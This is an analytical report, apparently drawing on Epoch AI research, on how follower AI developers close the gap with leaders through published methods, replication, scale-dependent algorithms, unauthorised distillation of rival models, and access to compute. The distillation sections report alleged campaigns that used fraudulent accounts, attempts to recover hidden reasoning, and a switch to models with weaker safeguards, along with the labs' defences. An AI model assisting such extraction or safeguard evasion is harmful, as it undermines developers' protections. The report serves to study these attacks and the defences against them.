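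The evidence on gossip is even weaker. ChinaTalk describes the "secret sauce" of top laboratories spreading into Substack newsletters, where anyone can read it. Private conversation presumably doesn't spread as far. Ho points out that knowledge also spreads between firms in the same region, which probably helps the compute-rich companies around San Francisco more than their rivals elsewhere. A smaller American developer may hear about a new method well before one in Beijing does. But outsiders can't tell whether a company heard about a method or found it independently.

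### Two replications

Knowing that a rival has succeeded helps followers even without leaked details. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and put serious effort into it.

The first is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the general approach, which was to compare related protein sequences using attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, and to predict the structure with a single trained system. The team didn't know AlphaFold 2's exact design or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

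RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but didn't match it. On the proteins from CASP14, a prediction contest, its average TM-score was 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. (The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, and Ho read both figures off a chart.) RoseTTAFold fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much as AlphaFold 2 did, so the undisclosed details evidently mattered.

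RoseTTAFold may have used less training compute than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that it used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹. For RoseTTAFold, Epoch assumes that 64 Nvidia V100 chips ran for four weeks at 30% of their peak speed, and it appears to use the peak without the chips' specialised matrix units. Including those units would raise the estimate to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, twice as much as AlphaFold 2. Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient overall.

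The second case is o1, which OpenAI released as a preview in September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but it didn't publish the recipe. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, and several other developers also had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its figure for o1 is ten times higher, at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this is a speculative guess based on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning training.

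The tenfold difference in training compute between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 is mainly a difference between their base models. Most of R1's total is the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3, the model it started from. If Epoch AI's assumptions are right, most of o1's total is the compute used to train GPT-4o. The totals therefore don't show how much compute either company used to learn how to train a model to reason, or that DeepSeek copied the method with a tenth of the compute OpenAI needed.

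Anthropic may have been much faster. Ho has heard a rumor, which he finds plausible, that it reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Turning a method into a product takes much longer than getting it to work in the laboratory. Even if the rumor is true, Anthropic didn't release its first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025, five months after the o1 preview.

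OpenAI had probably also finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start over both companies was longer than the gap between these dates.

### The limits of copying

A follower that copies a method needs time for experiments as well as for a new training run. If two months of experiments come before a three-month run, a leader whose effective compute grows 15× a year will roughly triple it in those five months. The large experiment budgets at MiniMax and Zhipu AI suggest that public papers and open models don't spare followers most of the experiments.

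A published method may also be worth less than its inventors claim. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, finds that papers introducing a method report much larger gains than later papers that compare it with alternatives. Gains from different methods also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues changed four parts of a modern Transformer back to older versions. Based on the effect of each part on its own, the modern design should have been 3.43 times as efficient as the older one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

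They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run badly, partly because the engine is old and partly because nothing else in the car fits it. A follower that copies one part of a leader's system could have the same problem in reverse, if that part works well only with other parts the leader hasn't disclosed.

Leaders copy followers too, and Ho takes this as a reason to doubt that copying narrows the gap much. But two-way copying can help the follower more if the leader has more to copy. Suppose that in one year the leader finds four methods and the follower finds one, each of which multiplies efficiency by 1.5. If both keep their methods secret, the leader's efficiency rises about 5-fold and the follower's 1.5-fold, so the leader is 3.4 times as efficient. If they share everything, both improve 7.6-fold and the leader no longer has an advantage in methods. Sharing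 would not close the tenfold gap in compute that Ho is asking about.

Real improvements vary much more in size than this. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that frontier companies regularly find gains of around 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and once in a while 10×. Whether a follower learns of a rare tenfold gain could therefore matter more than how many small ones it learns of.

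Economists call this kind of leakage a technological spillover and have studied it in other industries. In a study that Epoch AI cites, a 10% increase in research spending by firms working on similar technology is associated with a 2–3% rise in a firm's market value. If the relationship held for much larger changes, a tenfold increase in the other firms' research spending would multiply the firm's value by about 1.6 to 2. Ho doubts that an effect of this size could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

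He also warns that the comparison isn't direct. Market value depends on expected profits, and a company can become more valuable without getting any closer to its rivals' technology. It can also copy a great deal without becoming more valuable, if its competitors copy the same things and pass the savings on to customers. The result also describes what happens when other firms spend a little more on research, whereas an AI follower is drawing on research that a much larger rival has already done. The study is good evidence that firms benefit from each other's research, but it can't be used to estimate how many months of its lead a leading developer loses as a result.

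### Methods that work better at scale

Copying also helps some developers more than others. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the previous standard network design for language. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens. A Transformer compares each token with all the others at once. This takes more calculation for long texts, but chips can do the calculations in parallel.

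Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network in a range of sizes on the same collection of web text. All the networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. For each design they then fitted a curve of the form

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

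The Transformer's advantage depends on the amount of compute because the exponents differ. If a Transformer uses compute C, the compute an LSTM needs to match it grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's compute efficiency gain therefore grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute. The table gives the gains that the published curves imply.

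| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute efficiency gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6× | Experiments |
| 10¹⁷ | 37× | Upper end of the experiments |
| 10²⁰ | 540× | Extrapolation |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,600× | Extrapolation |

The figures vary somewhat between versions of the study. The study gives both 6.3× and 7.9× for the smallest scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which discusses the first version, gives 28× at about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The revised study puts the total gain at 3,360× for the largest models of 2023, close to the figure in the last row.

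That last row is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents have a large effect. Even if the curves were exactly right at 10¹⁶ FLOP, making the gap between the two exponents 25% narrower or wider would change the total gain to 485× or 35,860×. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs might close part of the gap.

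Sanderson and colleagues provide a partial check at a larger scale by estimating the Transformer's gain from the translation results in the original 2017 paper. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as a rival that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of 23×. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and roughly matched a system that used 52 times as much. Forethought reports an extrapolated gain of about 91× for the compute of that time. The gains from the translation results are lower, but well above what the experiments found at 10¹⁵ FLOP. The rivals were not all LSTMs and the task was different, so close agreement would have been surprising.

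The switch to the Chinchilla scaling law is the other large change whose benefit depends on scale. OpenAI's earlier rule put most of any extra compute into bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following that rule would make its model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla law, it would make the model 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. The formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a gain from switching of about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴.

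Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments to test for scale dependence, using models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for the same number of steps and measured how much compute each method saved relative to a plain version. In the table, a value below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
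|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (compares only some pairs of tokens) | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (stores less about earlier tokens) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation (keeps the network's internal values in a stable range) | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings (represent word order) | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two plus FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | 3.48× | 1.80× |

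The first two methods hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. Their results in the larger model may be too low, because both methods reached a lower loss than the plain version, which by the study's definition should give a value of at least 1. Sanderson and colleagues classify the other methods as independent of compute because they helped at both sizes. But these methods' combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so they may help small developers more than large ones. Both trends are uncertain because they rest on only two model sizes.

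Researchers disagree about other methods too. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant gain of about 2×. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute, with estimates of 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. By contrast, another paper it cites finds that data filtering helps small training runs, but that with enough compute it's best to keep all the data.

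The most important open question is whether reinforcement learning for reasoning works better at larger scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success, and because small models plateau at a much lower level than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from the Transformer at different scales, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning.

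### What a shared method does to the gap

Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's training compute and both use LSTMs. By the fitted curve, the part of the loss that training can remove is 14% lower for the leader than for the follower. If both switch to Transformers, the gap grows to 19%. Both models improve, but the leader's improves more, even though the two companies use the same method. The leader's tenfold advantage in training compute has become a 24-fold advantage in effective compute, which is the compute an LSTM would need to reach the same loss.

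The lead in months, however, stays the same. The follower still needs ten times its present compute to reach the leader's current level. If its training compute grows 5× a year, that takes 17 months with either design. During those months, its model is further behind the leader's than it would have been if both had kept the old design.

A follower whose compute stops growing benefits much less from new methods. According to Forethought, the first version of the MIT study implies an efficiency gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept scaling up at the frontier, but only 155× for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, even though both could use the same published methods. Chip restrictions could therefore also deprive a follower of much of the benefit of methods it already knows.

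The effect is modest for close followers. If methods depend on scale about as much as the Transformer does, a tenfold gap in compute adds a factor of 2.4. The factor is about 200 between a leader and a university group with a millionth of its compute. This could partly explain why small developers look so inefficient next to frontier companies, even when they use the same published methods.

It also makes rates of algorithmic progress harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, even though the developer has discovered nothing new. Some of the progress credited to the leaders' research may therefore come from running old, public methods at a larger scale. That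 part can't leak, because competitors already know the methods and lack only the compute.

Scale dependence might also help leaders discover methods first, since an idea that looks useless in a small test could be valuable in a large one. Josephson, a co-author of the Sanderson study, thinks this gives companies with a lot of compute a significant research advantage. He reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few training runs reach frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. Most universities can't afford nearly that many, but DeepSeek and other close followers can.

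A leader's head start in discovery may not last. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as everyone's compute grows. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps 100×, compared with 1,000× for a well-built one, and somebody would soon stumble on it. A follower that misses a method today because its experiments are too small may therefore find it without help once it has more chips.

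## How followers learn from the leaders' models

A follower can save some of the time and compute needed to copy a leader's methods by training on text generated by the leader's model. The saving in compute is probably several-fold, though there is little evidence for its size. In late 2026 the American laboratories began to cut off access to this text, which may eventually show how much followers depended on it.

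### Strict and loose distillation

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. In the strict sense, distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce all the probabilities of a "teacher" model. Torres traces this idea to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. In the loose sense, the student learns only from the text the teacher wrote.

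Suppose the teacher has written "The proof works by" and gives "induction" a probability of 70% and "contradiction" 25%. Strict distillation teaches the student both numbers. Loose distillation shows it a single word, usually "induction". If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, training tries to reduce

strict loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w), summed over all tokens w

loose loss = −ln q(w*), where w* is the token the teacher wrote

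The teacher samples each token with the probability it assigns to that token, so the loose loss equals the strict one on average. With enough text, both kinds of training push the student in the same direction, but loose distillation needs more text to do so.

Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't reveal the full probabilities, so their competitors have to use the loose kind of distillation. This is what most people in this debate mean by "distillation", and it is what the word means in the rest of this section. The technique is routine. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers distil their own models into smaller ones, and that OpenAI sells customers tools for doing so. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

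### Why worked solutions save compute

The leader's model learned many of its skills through reinforcement learning, which wastes most of its attempts. If a model solves a hard problem once in 50 tries and writes 10,000 tokens per try, it writes 500,000 tokens on average for each success. A follower that obtains the successful attempt gets the same solution from 10,000 tokens.

The solution also provides more information than the leader's own training signal did. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt, so it takes many attempts to learn which steps helped. A student model trained on a worked solution gets a target for every token.

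Distillation can also reduce the compute a follower needs for its own reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries needs 100 million tokens for each success, assuming 10,000 tokens per try. If training on the teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in ten, it needs only 100,000. This supports Wildeford's argument in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation also gives a follower a better starting point for its later models.

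### DeepSeek's students

In the best public experiment, DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It trained them on 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's Anson Ho describes this as distillation in the strict sense, but DeepSeek trained the models on the text of the examples, which an outsider could also have done.

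For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 40% of an H100's peak speed and $2 an hour, this costs a little over $1,000. Pre-training the student cost far more. In the compute column below, we assume that every Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, as the 72-billion-parameter version was. Epoch AI compiled the scores, which are for AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

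| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much a smaller student loses depends heavily on the test. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it scores only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. MATH was also the easiest of the three tests for R1, so it may be too easy to show what the smaller students lack.

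The largest student took about as much pre-training as its teacher and still scored lower on all three tests, so it isn't an example of getting the same capability from less pre-training. DeepSeek saved on reinforcement learning, because the students had none. Some of the difference between the models could also come from how well Alibaba and DeepSeek did their pre-training.

The table doesn't show what the student models could do before this training. According to The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times, one small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its best model. So about a thousand dollars of extra training can more than triple a score, if someone has already built both the teacher and a decent base model.

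### How large the saving is

Ho compares the Qwen students with models that were not distilled from a teacher. He finds that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. He distrusts these figures because they differ so much, and because a company that cares about only two tests can always do better on those two. A follower needs the whole range of skills to compete with the leader.

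Epoch AI has two pieces of indirect evidence about broader capabilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used techniques other than distillation, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper limit on distillation's effect. The second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which, judging by their speed, seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models are often clearly worse at factual knowledge, which votes on everyday questions can fail to show.

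One of these figures is for training tokens and the other is for parameters. Training compute is proportional to each, so either could mean a several-fold saving in compute, but only if nothing else changed. Ho tentatively guesses from this that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. He would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills.

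A threefold saving equals about five months of progress if effective compute grows 15× a year, and a little over three months if it grows 50× a year. This roughly matches Saif Khan's estimate in the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, though both numbers are guesses.

Catch-up rates and a four-month lag suggested that a close follower may be 1.2 to 2.7 times as efficient as the leader. If distillation provides a threefold saving, the same follower would be only 0.4 to 0.9 times as efficient as the leader without it. Followers' apparent efficiency could then come more from the leader's models than from better methods of their own.

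### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

According to Epoch AI, Nathan Lambert argues that a model typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason in many different settings. One likely reason is that a student model sees only the situations its teacher got into. If the student has a 1% chance at each step of doing something its teacher wouldn't have done, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without doing so. The teacher's solutions may not show how to recover from such a step, so the student has to learn that from its own mistakes.

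The companies accused of distillation seem to know this. In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers so that it could use the grades as scores in its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that Zhipu had Claude write training tasks and filter data, and that Alibaba had it help build simulated environments for a model to practise in. If these accounts are right, the followers were partly getting materials and engineering work for their own training. An experiment like DeepSeek's would miss this help because it only measures imitation.

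Learning from the leaders' models requires chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a student model's capability depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can obtain and how much compute is available to train it. A follower with few chips might therefore be unable to use all the text it collects.

Distillation is also limited to what the leader releases. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. A follower that relies on imitation may also neglect the systems it would need to move ahead. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told The Economist that having AI models build their own successors may take sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have.

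### The alleged campaigns

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February, it named three companies and counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it named seven companies and gave counts for five, totaling about 190 million exchanges between March and July.

| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September report |
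|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu AI | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

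Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start learning from a new model almost immediately, which may help explain how lags can be as short as three or four months.

Exchanges are hard to convert into an amount of training data. Lambert suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange for MiniMax, or roughly 130 billion in total, which he thinks is enough to "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls DeepSeek's use quite small and the likely effect of the three campaigns very mixed. He adds that most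 distillation is fairly harmless work, such as cleaning up existing data.

The September total would be nearly 2 trillion tokens by this estimate, but many of those exchanges may never have become training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. The counts, however, leave out whatever Anthropic failed to detect, anything taken from other American models, and transcripts that companies bought from resellers, as SenseTime allegedly did.

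OpenAI's accusations are less detailed. In its February memo to a House committee, as quoted by Just Security, it said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. It later described a July campaign by people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that this involved 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, and that OpenAI said they were "not necessarily successful". In an advisory on 8 September, American government agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

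Some evidence doesn't depend on the accusers' records. Chinese models resemble American ones in measurable ways and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Analysts have built a kind of family tree by comparing which words different models overuse, and it suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this, and he has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. The web contains a lot of text written by chatbots, so a model can pick up another's habits even if nobody queried the other model for that purpose.

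### The replies, and what the accusers stand to gain

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, though a company could train on a good deal of Claude's output and still say that its model wasn't created that way. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's charges in October. Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about the supply of GPUs, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP.

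The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times reports that few Chinese researchers think distillation is wrong, given that American laboratories built their own models on text they took freely from the internet. Fortune (2026) makes a similar comparison, citing Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The complaint about double standards is reasonable, but it is irrelevant to how much followers gain.

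Anthropic has a policy interest in these accusations as well as a commercial one. It has long supported controls on chip exports to China, and rapid Chinese progress makes it harder to argue that those controls work. Anthropic argues that distillation explains much of this progress and that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so the accusations strengthen its case for the controls. This interest doesn't make the accusations false, but nobody outside Anthropic has checked the counts, and SCSP, which shares Anthropic's concern, labels them unverified allegations.

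Published capability scores don't show how much of China's progress came from distillation either. SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The gap was at its narrowest more than a year before the campaigns for which Anthropic gives dates. There may well have been earlier distillation that nobody counted, but SCSP itself says that a narrowing gap can't show how much distillation contributed.

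Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, even in subjects that the exchanges barely covered. It gave no figures in the September report. Those figures would show how much distillation matters better than another count of exchanges would.

### The countermeasures

Leading developers usually hide a model's full reasoning and show users only a summary. The full reasoning makes especially good training data because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. In the summer of 2026, independent researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. The companies fixed that vulnerability and then added broader protections.

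Anthropic began phasing in its measures on 31 August. On 12 October it announced that distillers were extracting 90–99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. On 20 November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that in internal tests, automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% against the new GPT-6.2 Astra.

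Both companies measured these large effects on their own systems. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has audited Anthropic's figure and that distillers may have gone to other providers. Anthropic says that in an earlier case Zhipu, which wanted training data on hacking, gave up on the well-protected Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a rival's best model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will hold.

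A fall of 99% may still leave a useful amount. If the September total was nearly 2 trillion tokens, 1% of it would be 19 billion, almost five times what DeepSeek used to fine-tune the Qwen models. Those tokens would be spread over several companies, and matching a frontier model takes far more data than DeepSeek's experiment did. But if one follower still obtains outputs from a leader's model and uses them to train an open model, the others can train on that model's outputs without using an American company's models themselves.

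The companies hid their models' exact reasoning from customers. To study how much difference this makes, OpenAI trained copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. Some copies learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and others from what a customer would see: the answers, the use of software tools and summaries of the reasoning. The copies that learned from the exact reasoning generally did better on tests of hacking ability.

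That advantage shrank when OpenAI gave the students further reinforcement learning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the students with exact reasoning then led only at the largest amount of compute tested, while the others did better at smaller amounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* explains that this is the compute a student may use while answering.

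OpenAI concludes that hiding a model's reasoning can limit how much of its capability competitors can copy, and that seems right for hard problems that require long reasoning. But followers run their own reinforcement learning, so the relevant comparison is between models after that stage, when the benefit of having trained on the leader's reasoning is much less consistent. A follower that can train only on the answers may lose only part of what it gained from distillation. The study covers one kind of skill, so the result could be different for mathematics or scientific work.

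### What should happen to the gap

The countermeasures are a natural experiment because they reduced one kind of leakage within a few months while papers, open models and hiring continued as before. If distillation matters as much as Khan and Ho think, followers should fall further behind. The gap can't widen quickly, though, because even a follower that stopped improving would fall only one month further behind each month.

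The table starts from a four-month lag and assumes the leader keeps improving at the same pace. A follower at 50% of the leader's speed takes two months to make an improvement that the leader makes in one.

| Follower's speed compared with the leader's | Lag after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 75% | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 7 | 10 |
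| 0% | 7 | 10 | 16 |

At half speed, the lag would take eight months to double, so a slowdown that began in September 2026 would not produce Khan's result until about May 2027. The effect could come even later, because followers still have the transcripts they collected before the defences were in place and may use them to train models released in late autumn.

If distillation gives followers a fixed saving, the lag should eventually level off after they lose access to the leader's outputs. Losing a threefold saving would lengthen a four-month lag by three to five months, to between seven and nine. On the wake view, the lag would keep growing, because followers without those outputs would also improve more slowly from then on. On the common-stock view, the lag would grow for a while and then shrink as followers found substitutes. The three paths would look alike for about the first six months.

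The first data don't show the gap widening. The best open model was 93 days (about 3.1 months) behind in early December, while the best in June had been 3.4 months behind on the day it came out. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because little time had passed and the two figures may come from different methods. Even a fast follower slowed to half speed would have fallen only about six weeks further behind by then.

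The lag could grow for other reasons. Tighter rules on renting chips would slow the same companies at about the same time. Claude Fable 5.2 was so far ahead of the open models on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2026 that the measured lag may rise anyway until an open model catches up.

Comparisons between followers would avoid some of these problems. If Anthropic's counts are roughly right, Alibaba has more to lose from the defences than Xiaomi. Companies that relied on Claude for coding and reasoning should also fall behind more in those skills than in factual recall. The most useful comparison may be with ByteDance, which gave up distillation before the defences went up and said it was falling behind as a result. If the defences work and distillation matters, the other Chinese developers should now stop pulling away from ByteDance. A leap by the leader or a new chip rule would not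 obviously have that effect, because either would affect ByteDance too.

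## What a rival's GPUs would add to the leader

Besides defending against distillation, a leader can protect its lead by getting more chips. The quickest source may be a competitor that already has them running. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, and some proposals would have the American government give several companies' chips to one developer. A leader could use a rival's chips to train larger models and run more experiments. But if the rival stopped doing research, the leader would no longer learn from it.

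### How developers divide their compute

AI companies use their chips for experiments, final training runs and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on serving users and $5 billion on research and development, which covers experiments and training. These figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

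Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese followers that published their accounts when they went public.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
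| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These shares are rough estimates, because Denain and Wu had to make assumptions about how efficiently each company used its chips and what it paid for them. About 40% of MiniMax's training cost comes from a single model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is about 12%. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the money.

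Followers that can skip experiments by learning from the leaders should have higher shares than OpenAI. MiniMax does but Zhipu doesn't, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question.

A leader whose customers want more compute than it has could easily use a rival's chips to serve more customers instead of improving its models. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At Anthropic it took about 40% of compute spending that year, based on figures Epoch AI drew from press reports. Anthropic's share was at most 27% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), although revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Anthropic also told investors that its customers wanted more compute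 than it had.

The 2024 figures also suggest that a shortage of chips doesn't limit the size of final training runs. OpenAI could have doubled its spending on these runs by cutting the rest of its R&D compute by 11%. It may have had other reasons not to, since larger models cost more to serve and a single run needs many chips in one place. But a company that chooses to put most of its R&D compute into experiments would probably use most of a rival's chips the same way.

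### How much of the world's compute the leaders hold

Epoch AI measures a company's compute by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. At the end of 2025, its median estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for xAI. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies also use their chips for other purposes, such as recommending videos. DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

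The five companies together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used 10–15%, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. The world total is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold by then were already running. It was equivalent to about 16 million H100s if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

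A leader can grow without taking chips from its closest rivals. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling about every six months. At that rate, taking over a rival with as much compute would save OpenAI about six months of acquiring chips.

This could change within a few years. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. By then their compute couldn't grow much faster than the world's chip production allowed, and getting a rival's chips would be one of the few ways to exceed that rate.

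### The gain from larger training runs

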